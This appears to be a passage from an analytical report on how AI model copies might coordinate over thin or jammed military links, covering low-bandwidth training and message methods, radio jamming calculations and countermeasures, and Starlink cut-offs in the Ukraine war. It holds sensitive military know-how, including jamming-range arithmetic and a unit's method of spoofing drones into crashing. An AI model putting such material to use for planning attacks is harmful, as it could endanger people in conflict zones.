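Researchers have greatly reduced how much data separate sites must exchange to train a model together. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging the accumulated change in its weights. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends the change in pieces while training continues, so the machines don't stand idle. SparseLoCo, also from 2025, sends only the largest few per cent of the changes and rounds them to 2 bits each. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained with SparseLoCo over ordinary internet connections in 2026.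 The messages were more than 100 times smaller than the full list of changes, but each was still around 2 gigabytes, which the army data radio would need more than four hours to send.

So A and B could use fibre or a good satellite link overnight to merge what they have learned, but they could hardly do so during a battle. If the new knowledge comes from text, A can send less data by sending B the text and having B run the same training step itself. A million tokens of reports and their outcomes come to 17 million bits, which the radio can send in 17 seconds.

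### Passing internal states instead of words

Patel's automated firm depends on copies that exchange internal numbers instead of words. Two methods from 2025 show this can work. One of them, Cache-to-Cache, uses a small trained network to translate one model's KV cache into a form that a different model can merge with its own cache. Its developers reported accuracy roughly 3 to 5 percentage points higher than when the models exchanged text, in about half the time. Copies of the same model would not need the translator.

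LatentMAS is closer to the case of A and B, because its agents run on the same model and need no extra training. Each agent reasons by feeding its last internal result back in as input instead of choosing a word, then passes its KV cache to the next agent. On nine benchmarks, its reported accuracy was up to 14.6% higher than that of other methods, with 71% to 84% fewer output tokens and answers about four times as fast.

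These agents exchanged their caches inside one computer system, where moving gigabytes is easy. The largest model in the tests, Qwen3-14B, has 40 layers and stores about 164,000 bytes per token. The cache for 1,000 tokens would take 22 minutes to send over the army data radio, while the same tokens as text would take less than a fiftieth of a second. A could reduce the load by sending only what B cannot recompute, which is the series of internal results that A fed back to itself. Each result is a list of 5,120 numbers, or about 82,000 bits, so sending 50 of them would take four seconds. That is feasible over a working radio link, but each list takes as long to send as about 4,800 tokens of text. Patel's picture is plausible for copies in a data centre, but text is usually the better choice between two vehicles.

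### What a short message is worth

If A can send only a sentence or two, their value depends on what B does with them. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, studied pairs of language models in which a sender sees the whole situation and a receiver takes the next step from a limited local view. They define the value of a message as the improvement in the receiver's next decision:

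value = gain − tax

The gain is how much the message would reduce the receiver's errors if the receiver used it as well as possible. The tax is the gap between that best use and what the receiver actually does, for instance because a long message distracts it. A message can therefore do harm even if every word is true. Xie and colleagues also prove that a message can contain everything needed for the right decision and still leave the receiver guessing, because the receiver cannot use the information in the form it arrives in.

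In experiments, a short message helped the receiver on one benchmark and hurt it on another. On ContextBench, where the receiver needed to know about code it could not see, it got 63.3% of steps right alone, 77.5% with a short message from a larger model, and 29.4% with the sender's entire context. On ToolSandbox, where the local view already contained most of what the receiver needed, a short message reduced its score from 88.9% to 65.3%.

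Xie and colleagues also ran the tests with two copies of the same small model, one at each end. The messages did not lower the score on ToolSandbox, which was 91.7%, but they lowered the ContextBench score from 63.3% to 56.5%. Copies may well write messages that suit each other, as Sotala expected, but that doesn't make them good at picking out what matters. The ToolSandbox figures come from only 72 steps, so small differences there mean little.

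Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* that a message can closely resemble what the receiver already has and still contain the one fact it lacks. They suggest estimating a message's value by comparing the task's outcome when the message arrives with its outcome when the message is withheld or delayed. Copy A could run a version of this test before transmitting to copy B. It would apply the policy they share to its best guess of B's context, once with the message and once without, and send the message only if the decision changes. If the convoy would leave at ten without the news of the bridge but stay with it, the message is worth sending. The test fails if A has guessed B's context wrongly.

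Agents can also learn what to leave out of their messages. *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on agents that learn to fight StarCraft battles as a team. Shrinking the messages from 30% to 5% of the size of an agent's observation lowered win rates, most sharply when each agent had only a few others to talk to, because each message then mattered more. The researchers then added random noise to the messages during training and penalised the agents for every detail that stood out from the noise, so that a detail was worth sending only if its usefulness outweighed the penalty. The agents did as well as before or better with 67% to 83% fewer numbers per message. The benefit was largest when message size was most limited and disappeared when there was plenty of space. But these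 agents had trained together on the same kind of battle, and two copies facing something new would not have learned a code for it.

### Commanders that must remember the same things

An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows why running the same program is not enough for copies to make the same decisions. The post *postmodern warfare* argues that swarms of 10,000 small drones must be autonomous because there isn't enough radio spectrum to control them all remotely. A commenter who builds embedded systems proposed giving many vehicles in a swarm a copy of the same deterministic commander program, so that identical input always leads to identical orders. At each time step, three to five commanders would broadcast their orders, and if the orders differed, the vehicles would follow the majority. Destroying or jamming one commander would then not impair the swarm.

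A critic with the username TLW asked how the commanders could be sure they had the same information. The Space Shuttle's redundant computers sometimes disagreed, even though careful engineers had wired them together and they were not under attack. The proposer answered that a commander could miss a few updates without harm because it was "stateless", meaning it would compute its orders afresh each time from the latest observations and the values the group had agreed on in the previous step.

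TLW replied that the danger was half the commanders receiving an update and half missing it. Each vehicle would follow the majority of the commanders it happened to hear, so the swarm would split at random. A stateless commander also forgets an enemy tank as soon as the tank drives behind a building. If the commander's memory is sent with each update instead, the link's data rate limits how much it can remember.

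The proposer suggested sending only the changes and gave the computer game Age of Empires as a precedent. *1500 Archers on a 28.8* (Bettner and Terrano, 2001), an article for the games industry site Gamasutra, explains that sending each unit's position, health and current action over the modems of the time would have limited the game to 250 moving units. Each player's computer therefore ran the whole battle itself, and the computers exchanged only the players' commands. Sending tokens instead of a KV cache saves bandwidth in the same way. It also has the same weakness, because both methods rely on separate machines computing the same result. According to Gaffer On Games' *What Every Programmer Needs To Know About Game Networking*, it is exceptionally hard to make a game play out identically on every machine.

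TLW objected that a list of changes is useless to a commander with no stored state to apply it to. Commanders that do store a state are subject to the CAP theorem, a result about databases spread over several computers. When the network splits, the computers either continue separately and let their records diverge, or stop and wait until the link returns. Age of Empires waits, but waiting could be fatal in a battle.

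TLW then gave an example in which merging the records later does not help. Armies A and B are fighting army X, which can beat either of them alone but loses to both together. X can stay at home, or attack along path P, which only A can see, or path Q, which only B can see. With a working link, A and B always find X and meet it together. Suppose the link fails and X comes along Q. B sees this, but A knows only that P is empty, so it has to guess whether X is on Q or at home. By choosing its move at random, X wins half the time, even if A and B run the same program.

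The proposer accepted TLW's objections as correct but did not think they ruined the design, because the coordination data would be small except for map updates, and a vehicle that lost contact would keep fighting on its last orders. That seems right for the amount of data. In the proposer's design, each update also included a hash, a short code computed from the commander's stored state. If two commanders' hashes differ, they know that their memories differ. A and B could compare their lists of reports the same way by sending a few hundred bits. But a hash only reveals the disagreement, and to repair it someone must send the missing report over a working link. The proposer also foresaw a subtler failure, in which a small group of vehicles sees an enemy slip past while it is cut off, and when contact returns, the software drops the sighting because it has no bearing on the current situation.

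## Radio jamming and the limits of resisting it

To repair a disagreement between their records, A has to get the missing report to B, and an enemy can try to jam it. Jamming attacks the receiving end of a link. *EW 102*, a textbook on electronic warfare, gives the example of a drone sending data to a ground station. Even a jammer close to the drone has to overpower the signal at the station. An enemy who wants to keep A's report from B must therefore jam B's receiver. Jamming A's receiver would block only B's replies, but without them A would not know whether the report had arrived.

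### Comparing the jammer with the signal

As a radio wave travels outward, its power spreads over an ever larger sphere, so the power that reaches an antenna falls with the square of the distance. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *The Friis Equation*, a lesson for cadets, gives the received power as

P_R = P_T G_T G_R λ² / (4πR)²

where P_T is the transmitter's power, R the distance and λ the wavelength. The gains G_T and G_R measure how strongly the transmitting and receiving antennas concentrate on each other's direction. An antenna that treats all directions alike has a gain of 1.

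The same equation gives the power J that reaches the receiver from a jammer. Dividing J by the power S of the wanted signal gives the jamming-to-signal ratio. The wavelength and the receiving antenna's gain cancel out, which leaves

J/S = (P_J G_J) / (P_T G_T) × (R_T / R_J)²

where P_J and G_J are the jammer's power and gain, R_T is the distance from the transmitter to the receiver, and R_J is the distance from the jammer to the receiver. The formula assumes a clear line of sight, a receiving antenna that is equally sensitive in both directions, and a jammer that puts all its power into the band the receiver uses.

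An exercise in the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* shows how a small change in distance can decide whether jamming works. A transmitter 80 km from a missile site sends it reports about an approaching aircraft, using 1,000 watts and a gain of 3. The aircraft jams the site from 75 km away with 2,000 watts and a gain of 20. J/S is about 15, but the link survives because the receiver can tolerate interference up to about 17 times as strong as the signal. If the aircraft flew 4 km closer, the jamming would succeed.

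A jammer can make up for very low power by being close to the receiver. Suppose A and B are on the ground 300 km apart, below each other's horizon, and a relay drone flies midway between them, at least 1,300 metres up. It transmits to B with 100 watts and an antenna gain of 10. An enemy patrol hides a 1-watt jammer with a gain of 1, about as strong as a walkie-talkie, 1.5 km from B. The drone's power multiplied by its gain is 1,000 times the jammer's, but the jammer is 100 times closer, which raises its relative strength at B by 100², or 10,000. The jammer-to-signal ratio (J/S) is therefore 10, and an ordinary radio would lose the signal. Trees, hills and reflections would probably weaken the jammer's signal more than the drone's, so the real ratio might be lower, but the enemy could also bring a stronger jammer.

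### Spreading the signal over a wide band

One defence is to send a slow message over a much wider band than it needs. In direct-sequence spreading, which GPS satellites use, the transmitter multiplies each bit of the message by a long, fast sequence of +1s and −1s that looks random. The receiver multiplies the incoming signal by the same sequence and adds up the results for each bit.

Suppose the sequence has N steps per bit and each step of the wanted signal arrives with amplitude a. After the receiver's multiplication, all N steps have the same sign and add up to N × a, which is a power of N²a². An enemy without the sequence can only send interference that doesn't match it. If that interference has amplitude j, its N steps come out with random signs and mostly cancel, which leaves a power of about Nj². The signal has gained a factor of N on the jammer. This factor is the processing gain:

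processing gain = radio band / data rate

A link that carries 2,000 bits per second over a band of 20 million hertz (20 MHz) has a processing gain of 10,000, or 40 decibels (dB), a unit equal to ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A simple receiver needs the signal to be about ten times as strong as the interference after processing, so this link works until the jammer is 1,000 times as strong as the signal at the receiver. In the example, the patrol would have to move its jammer from 1.5 km to 150 metres from B to block this link.

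Spreading lowers the data rate; the same band could carry 133 million bits per second over a strong, unjammed link. It also does nothing against thermal noise in the receiver's circuits, and it fails if the enemy obtains the sequence. Military radios generate the sequence from a secret key loaded at both ends beforehand, and they need closely matched clocks. Copies still need the key, because if A and B computed the sequence only from their shared weights, an enemy who captured one vehicle could compute it too.

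### How jamming thins a link

A radio that can lower its data rate becomes harder to jam each time it does so, so a stronger jammer often slows a link before cutting it. With the simple receiver described above, the highest data rate is the width of the radio band divided by (10 × J/S). The table shows this rate for B's 20 MHz link, first with the 1-watt jammer and then with a 1,000-watt one, at 17 bits per token.

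| J/S | 1-watt jammer at | 1,000-watt jammer at | Bits per second | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 km | 150 km | 2 million | 118,000 |
| 10 | 1.5 km | 47 km | 200,000 | 11,800 |
| 100 | 470 m | 15 km | 20,000 | 1,180 |
| 1,000 | 150 m | 4.7 km | 2,000 | 118 |
| 10,000 | 47 m | 1.5 km | 200 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 15 m | 470 m | 20 | 1 |

At 2,000 bits per second, the link carries about 118 tokens a second. If A writes 100 tokens a second, everything it writes could reach B as A writes it. The news about the bridge takes a fraction of a second to send, and the 20,000 tokens that A has taken in since six o'clock take just under three minutes. Compressed video needs 2,500 times the link's capacity. A single large camera image would take 17 to 25 minutes, so it might not arrive before the convoy leaves in 20 minutes.

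Human officers could communicate less over the same link. The standard speech compression for military radios needs at least 600 bits per second for each voice, so the link could carry about three voices, each speaking two or three words a second. The link can carry about 90 words of text a second, but people cannot write or read that fast.

The bottom rows of the table are optimistic. Before a receiver can decode anything, it has to line up its sequence with the incoming one, which is hard when the signal is far weaker than the interference. A very strong jammer can also overload the receiver's amplifier, and no later processing can undo that. A radio with a fixed data rate keeps that rate until J/S passes its limit, then stops working.

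### Frequency hopping and jammers that follow

A radio can also resist jamming by changing frequency many times a second, in a pattern that both ends compute from a secret key. The actress Hedy Lamarr and the composer George Antheil patented an early version in 1942, in which a piano roll would switch a torpedo's guidance signal among 88 frequencies. SINCGARS, a US military radio, hops 111 times a second between 30 and 88 MHz, a range with room for 2,320 channels of 25 kHz each. An enemy who doesn't know the pattern can spread the jamming power evenly over all the channels, putting 1/2,320 of it in each, or jam a few channels and spoil only the hops that land there. Error-correcting codes can restore the message if the share of spoiled hops is small.

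Hopping, like spreading, needs extra bandwidth, because a radio occupies a wide range of frequencies but uses only one narrow channel at a time. Hazra and Harshan (2026), in *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers*, call hopping spectrally inefficient for this reason and consider it unsuitable for networks that need high data rates.

These defences work best against noise jamming, in which the enemy transmits strong interference. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret compares a drone's radio link to a song and noise jamming to a very powerful speaker. If the listener can still make out the words, Secret says, he can play another rapper at the same speed, meaning that a jammer can transmit interference that resembles the signal. In spoofing, the enemy instead sends a false message that the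 receiver accepts as genuine, such as a command that seems to come from the drone's operator.

A reactive jammer listens for a transmission and then jams the frequency where it detects one. To beat a hopping radio, its interference must reach the receiver before the next hop. At 111 hops a second, each hop lasts nine milliseconds, long enough for a radio wave to travel 2,700 km, so the detour through the jammer hardly matters and the jammer only needs fast electronics. At 10,000 hops a second, the detour and the electronics together must take less than 100 microseconds, but a jammer 1.5 km from B adds at most 3 km to the signal's path, or 10 microseconds. For the detour alone to defeat this jammer, A and B would need to hop about 100,000 times a second, which takes faster radios and more exact clocks.

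### Antennas that shut out the jammer

The formula for J/S assumed that B's antenna is equally sensitive towards the relay drone and the jammer. If it isn't, J/S is multiplied by the antenna's gain towards the jammer divided by its gain towards the drone. The U.S. Air Force Academy calculates that a dish half a metre wide has a gain of about 182 at 2.7 billion hertz. If B pointed such a dish at the relay drone, and the jammer stood off to the side where the dish has a gain of about 1, J/S would fall from 10 to about 0.05. According to JED's *jamming efficacy of communications links* (2022), better communication and better jamming both come mostly from better antennas, so the enemy can use a dish as well. B also has to know where the drone is and keep the dish pointed at it while driving. If the jammer is nearly in line with the drone, the dish amplifies both signals.

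An array of several small antennas can instead block signals from the jammer's direction. According to GPS World, signals from two antennas can cancel each other for waves from certain directions, and adding antennas makes it possible to place such a null, or blind spot, where a jammer is. The receiver multiplies each antenna's signal by an adjustable weight, which changes its strength and timing, and then adds the signals together. With two antennas, it can choose weights that make the jammer's two contributions cancel. The wanted signal survives because it comes from another direction and so reaches the antennas with a different time gap.

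Each jammer that the receiver has to cancel puts one condition on the antenna weights. An array of N antennas has N weights, but multiplying them all by the same number scales the signal and the interference equally, so the receiver can cancel at most N − 1 jammers. Eight antennas can therefore cancel seven jammers, and an enemy can defeat them with eight cheap jammers in different places.

Fante and Vaccaro, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Space-Time-Polarization Cancellation of Broadband Interference*, raised this limit with antennas that receive two polarisations (directions in which a wave's electric field vibrates), so that each antenna supplies two signals instead of one. In their simulations of GPS receivers, N such antennas could cancel at most 2N − 1 jammers. Two antennas cancelled three jammers, and four reduced the interference from up to six very strong jammers to within a factor of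 two of the ordinary noise level.

Echoes can lower the limit again. A jammer's signal may reach B both directly and by reflection off a hillside or a building, with a slightly different delay on each path. *Single-Antenna Jammers in MIMO-OFDM Can Resemble Multi-Antenna Jammers* (2023) shows that on a wide channel the array must cancel each distinct delay separately, so a single jammer can use up several of the array's N − 1 cancellations. The paper suggests using narrow channels instead, either one at a lower data rate or several side by side.

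### More power, shorter hops, lasers and cable

Transmitting with ten times the power divides the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) by ten. On a thinned link, this allows ten times the data rate, or forces the jammer to move to about a third of its original distance to do the same harm. The extra power drains batteries faster and makes the transmitter easier for the enemy to locate, and the jammer can raise its power too.

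Relays shorten the distance, which the formula squares. If a second drone flies 15 km from B and passes on the first drone's signal, the last hop is ten times shorter and J/S falls by a factor of 100, as much as it would if the transmitter's power rose from 100 to 10,000 watts. However, the enemy can jam or shoot down each relay, and each one adds some delay. A network with several routes can send messages around a jammed area if at least one route avoids it.

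A laser link is much harder to jam than a radio link, because the receiver's narrow telescope only lets in light from the transmitter's direction. A jammer would have to be almost on the line between the two ends. But both ends have to aim very precisely, and fog, cloud, smoke or a hill can block the beam. A radio jammer cannot affect light inside a fibre-optic cable. A cable suits two fixed bases, but someone has to lay it, a vehicle connected to it cannot go far, and the enemy can cut it.

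### What a better designer could change

A very capable AI might design better radios than people do, but some of the limits would still apply to it. The simple receiver in the example receives 2,000 bits per second when the jammer is 1,000 times as strong as the signal. Under the same conditions, Shannon's formula gives a maximum of about 29,000 bits per second for a jammer that fills the band with noise. The best possible waveform and error-correcting code would therefore increase the data rate by a factor of about 14, and the best codes in use today already achieve most of that increase.

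Adapting to the jammer's behaviour can gain much more when the jammer is reactive. In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) simulated a transmitter that learns by trial and error. The jammer had 100 times the transmitter's maximum power and switched on only when it detected a transmission. The transmitter learned to keep its signal just below the jammer's detection threshold, which it did not know at the start. Their totals work out at an average of 1.8 bits per second for each hertz of radio band, against 0.02 for a transmitter that always used full power. Without jamming, full power would have reached about 3.5. When the jammer moved closer to the transmitter, jamming rose sharply, but the transmitter lowered its power and recovered within a few practice rounds.

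This large gain depends on a weakness in the jammer. If the jammer transmitted all the time, staying quiet would achieve nothing, and the learning transmitter would be back to about 0.02.

Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten pairs of radios to share channels with one reactive jammer. The pairs trained together, with help from a central system that saw everything. Afterwards, each pair chose its channel and power from its own measurements, and they avoided each other and the jammer without exchanging messages. With ten channels, they did almost as well as an ideal planner that always knows what the jammer is doing. With four, the gap was wider, and even the ideal planner does badly, because it can put only three pairs on free channels at full power and a fourth on the jammed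 channel at low power, while the other six stay silent. Shared training replaced the messages the pairs would otherwise have needed to divide up the channels, but it could not make up for the shortage of channels.

Hazra and Harshan assume a jammer that blocks the victim's frequency while machine-learning classifiers watch the other frequencies for signs that the victim has moved. In their scheme, the victim moves to the frequency of a nearby helper, which in one version also passes on the victim's message. Both adjust their power so that the energy on each frequency looks much as it did before. In tests with real radios, the classifiers usually failed to detect the move, so the jammer would go on blocking a frequency the victim no longer relied on. The scheme requires the victim and the helper to share a channel, and it fails against an enemy with enough power to jam both frequencies.

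The usable band is also limited. Higher frequencies have more room, and The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukrainian and Russian drone pilots have moved their video there, in some cases beyond the reach of Secret's equipment. But hills and buildings block these signals more easily, and halving the wavelength cuts the received power to a quarter if the antenna gains stay the same. The enemy can also buy equipment for the new frequencies, and the electronic-warfare analyst Thomas Withington told the newspaper that any advantage is temporary.

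## Lost links in the war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have jammed each other's radios since 2022, and in 2026 each also lost much of its satellite service almost overnight, Russia in February and Ukraine in October. These two cut-offs are the closest thing there is to an experiment on what an army can still do without its best link. The evidence is messy, because much else changed at the same time and most of the figures come from the armies themselves.

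### Drones under jamming

The most common strike drone near the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft loaded with explosives that a pilot steers by live video. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units' hit rate had fallen to between 30% and 50%, and that for new pilots it could be as low as 10%. The official blamed mainly jamming (Hunder, *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems*).

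The figures come from one unnamed official, and it is hard to tell from them how much of the loss was due to jamming. A new pilot faces the same jammers as an experienced one, so much of the gap between them must come from skill. The official also predicted a hit rate of around 80% for drones that use AI to steer themselves. Actual hits are hard to count because crews often can't see what happens near a jammer. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had sold more than 15,000 copies of software that flies a drone into a target its pilot has picked, but it could confirm only three destroyed tanks, along with many strikes on supply targets.

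What a drone does after it loses its link depends on its programming, and an enemy can learn the rule. Secret, the Ukrainian officer who compared jamming to a loudspeaker, told The Kyiv Independent that some Russian drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. His unit jams such a drone until it turns round, stops until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. For a time, the unit also sent drones a false command to reconnect to their operators, which made them disconnect, fail to reconnect and crash. Each method presumably worked on every drone with the same software. AI copies would have a similar weakness because they share a policy, though copies with different contexts might not all be vulnerable to the same method.

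Overnight, Secret's unit can lose its ability to bring down a type of drone because Russian engineers have changed the drone's programming or hardware. New equipment takes much longer to get. The unit needed around 150 devices, and one order for 12, which depended on American chips, took ten or eleven months to arrive.

Some pilots now control their drones through a thin optical fibre instead of by radio, so radio jammers cannot affect the link. The weight of the fibre spool reduces the explosives each drone can carry, and the fibre can snag or break. Most of Ukraine's short-range drones still use radio, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal.

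For longer flights, both armies use mesh networks, in which drones pass radio signals on to other drones. The equipment is expensive, the video often arrives late, and the extra drones need extra crews.

Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, avoids most of these problems. Its terminals point a narrow beam up at satellites in low orbits, away from jammers on the ground, and the link is fast enough for live video. But every terminal depends on SpaceX, which can turn it off.

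### Russia loses Starlink

SpaceX doesn't sell Starlink in Russia, so Russian units smuggled terminals in through other countries. Around the end of 2025 they began attaching the terminals to cheap winged drones called Molniya, which carry up to 10 kg of explosives. *Starlink Shutdown Blunts Russia’s Newest Battlefield Advantage* (Malenko, 2026) gives Ukrainian estimates of $500 to $800 for the drone and $300 to $500 for the terminal. With Starlink, the drone's range depended on its battery instead of its radio. The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet, describes videos of strikes 50 to 250 km behind the front.

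By 31 January 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX had arranged for Starlink terminals in Ukraine to lose their connection above 90 km/h. SpaceX then disconnected every terminal not on a whitelist of devices registered with the Ukrainian authorities. Reports date this step between 1 February (Adams, *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces*, BBC) and 5 February (*Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, 2026, a bulletin from OSW, a Polish state research institute).

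Russian units still had ordinary radios and telephones, but many lost their live video, which needs far more data than a combat radio can carry. The Insider quotes a Russian war correspondent who wrote that most command posts had no drone footage, and a Ukrainian communications specialist who said that Russian soldiers in his area had gone back to field telephones. A Ukrainian soldier told Adams that it became easier to understand what the Russians opposite him were doing once they had switched to radio.

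Within days, Russia began replacing what it had lost. By 9 February, according to OSW, it was sending large numbers of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites to the front and using mesh networks more to steer its drones. The replacements were worse. Ukrainian officials told Malenko that the dishes were much larger and so easier to spot and destroy. Yamal satellites are geostationary, so a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 13 metres in the time it takes a picture to reach the pilot and a command to return. Gonets, another Russian system, can send only short text messages (Kolomychenko, 2026, *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*).

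Estimates of how long Russia would need to recover fully were guesses. A former Ukrainian intelligence officer thought Ukraine had a couple of months to exploit the gap, while the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, expected Russia to have no adequate replacement for three to five years.

### How much the February cut-off changed

Estimates of the effect vary widely, partly because they measure different things. A Ukrainian drone operator told Adams that the Russians had lost half their capacity to attack. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung estimates that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20% to 40% less effective, and Kyiv Post (2026) cites reports that infantry assaults fell by 20% to 30%. The lowest figure came from the Ukrainian army's spokesman for the southern front, who told Malenko that drone attacks there had dropped by as much as 15%. He added that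 the weather had changed and Russian forces had regrouped at the same time. He had reason to claim a larger drop, so his figure deserves more trust than the operator's.

The Ukrainian General Staff recorded 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 a day from 2 to 8 February. The Insider puts the average for January and February at around 180 a day, so 1 February was unusually violent and the following week was roughly normal. The drop also came three days before the terminals were cut off, if OSW's date is right.

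Evidence from a single place is sometimes better because it ties effects more closely in time to the outage. An aerial reconnaissance operator in a Ukrainian brigade saw artillery, mortar and drone attacks fall sharply on the day the terminals stopped working, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita (2026). Naber (2026), in *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline*, describes radio calls that the brigade's listening post intercepted. In one, a Russian soldier complained that his side had only "radios, cables and pigeons" left. The brigade chose which recordings to share, but they fit what Russian pro-war bloggers, who had no wish to flatter Ukraine, were writing at the time.

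Ukrainian forces attacked in the south-east on 8 and 9 February and retook 201 square kilometres in a few days, the news agency AFP calculated from maps by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. However, Russia had controlled only 72 of those square kilometres and had merely claimed the other 129, according to the breakdown that BSS, the Bangladeshi news agency, published with AFP's report. The Insider mentions a more cautious estimate of 49 square kilometres for the advance. A month later, The Moscow Times (2026) reported that the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState still marked the area as a "grey zone" that neither side firmly held. The spokesman for Ukraine's Southern Command disputed that there had been a big counter-offensive.

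Other things could have helped the attack, including the slowdown of Telegram, the messaging app on which many Russian units shared coordinates and drone footage. Russia's internet regulator slowed the app on 10 February. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 11, 2026* (2026) attributes the opening to both the Starlink and the Telegram restrictions. However, the slowdown is unlikely to have triggered the attack, which had begun a day or two earlier, and Kolomychenko reports that the authorities postponed the slowdown in the war zone.

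Ukraine's own planning is harder to rule out. Conflict Intelligence Team (2026), a group of investigators who follow the war, writes that Ukraine moved some forces from the Pokrovsk area to the attack. Ukraine had its own reasons to attack. It wanted to stop the Russian advance near the town of Huliaipole and probably to show Donald Trump that it could still attack. Moving troops between sectors and preparing them usually takes longer than the few days between the cut-off and the attack, so Ukraine had probably planned part of the operation before the cut-off.

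The Russian army was also still advancing elsewhere. OSW's bulletin of 10 February describes gains near Sloviansk, Lyman and Kostiantynivka. If losing Starlink had crippled Russian command, the effect should have shown along the whole front. The Russian defence ministry said the cut-off had not affected drone operations at all, but even pro-war commentators dismissed this claim. Kolomychenko seems to have been about right in expecting slower communication, poorer coordination of mobile groups and trouble sending drone footage, but no collapse of command. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, reports a similar assessment from Colonel Ants Kiviselg, the head of Estonian military intelligence. He said the cut-off had disrupted orders to fire and coordination between units, but the chain of command had not collapsed.

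The clearest effect was on the drones that had carried the terminals. A crew that relies on a satellite link to attack a truck 100 km behind the front can't make that attack without it. Relay drones could restore some of the range, but they required more crews and aircraft.

### Ukraine's drones hit a speed limit

Ukraine's drones had meanwhile come to depend on Starshield, a version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under US government contracts. The speed limit that had grounded the Russian drones did not apply to it. During 2026, Ukraine used drones with Starshield to attack Russian supply lines beyond the range of short-range drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 31, 2026* (2026) reports a Ukrainian corps's claim that its drones controlled traffic around cities 50 to 90 km behind the front.

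On the night of 13 October, the connections began to drop in flight. Reports agree that this happened above certain speeds, but they give different figures. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) gives a range of 72 to 161 km/h for different drones and units, and says that the limit rose to 160 km/h on 15 October. Meduza (2026) instead describes a limit of 160 km/h at first, a fall to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day, and a later rise. Some units lost the link for 10 to 20 seconds at a time at 110 to 120 km/h, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). A drone at that speed flies 300 to 670 metres during such a gap.

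Normal service returned on 24 October. By 10 November, the 161 km/h limit was back, and by the end of the month it reportedly applied only over land that Russia occupies.

Who ordered the limits on Starshield in Ukraine is still in dispute. Two American officials and one from another Western country told Reuters that the decision came from the White House, according to TVN24's Polish report *Decyzja w sprawie ograniczenia systemu Starshield w Ukrainie "zapadła w Białym Domu"*. The Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, had ordered them after talking to Trump and others in the administration. Musk said the US military sets such limits, the US defence secretary said his department had given no such order, and SpaceX said nothing had changed.

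A technical fault seemed possible in the first days but became much less likely. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega reported in *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (2026) that Ukrainian specialists ran the terminals at 180 km/h inside the European Union without losing the connection. A fault would also be unlikely to return after two weeks of normal service and affect only the occupied territories.

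News reports most often quote a figure from Oko Gora, a Ukrainian project that counts strikes from open sources. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that on the first day the project recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment than the average for the month before. One Ukrainian commander said that his unit had lost drones worth more than $1 million in the first night. Both figures come from the time when crews were most surprised. They were losing aircraft to a limit they didn't know about, and some had probably stopped flying to find out what was wrong. The 71% may also be too high because a strike drone sends its video over the same link that steers it, so a hit during a dropout may leave no recording to count.

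Even so, this cut-off gives better evidence than the one in February. The limit started, stopped and started again, with no sign that the weather or the armies' positions changed in the same pattern. The cut-off also allows a comparison between types of equipment, because it disrupted drones that needed a satellite and had to fly fast, while stationary terminals and short-range drones on ordinary radio worked much as before.

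Interceptors, the drones that Ukraine sends up to destroy other drones, can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones if they lose their link at 161 km/h, because the jet-powered drones fly at 350 to 600 km/h. Strike drones can still fly below that speed, but some normally fly about twice as fast. A drone crosses 100 km of defended territory in 19 minutes at 320 km/h and in 37 minutes at 160 km/h, so slowing down gives the defenders about twice as long to shoot at it. A pilot with the call sign Loza told Mint that he now often needs more drones to hit one target, and described the result as a gradual loss of efficiency.

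Units reacted within hours, mostly by trial and error. Crews from one brigade kept testing how fast they could fly before the link dropped, and changed their tactics to match. Others turned to mesh networks, mobile phone networks or HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service that needs specialists on hand during a mission. Seven weeks after the first dropouts, the manufacturer Ptashka Drones presented a strike drone whose top speed of 140 km/h kept it under the limit. But in late November, the founder of a Ukrainian analysis group told Mint that Ukraine had no fully viable alternative to Starlink.

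Ukraine had not yet lost much ground by then as a result of losing the speed. In October, Axe (2026) warned in *Starlink helped Ukraine pull off Operation Vivaldi* that Russia might retake the 277 square kilometres north of Lyman that Ukraine had won in that operation, because the drones holding the line now had the speed limit. A month later, analysts were still warning of Russian offensives in the following year. Supplies that reach the front take time to turn into an attack, so a cut-off that lets them through could do its worst damage months later.

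### A pilot without a drone and a copy without a message

The 71% does not measure how badly AI copies would do if they lost contact with each other. When a Starshield connection drops, the drone is cut off from its pilot in a bunker and has nothing on board to interpret the camera's picture. An AI model running on the drone would still see the target and could decide what to do, though a small drone could not carry a full copy of the model at headquarters.

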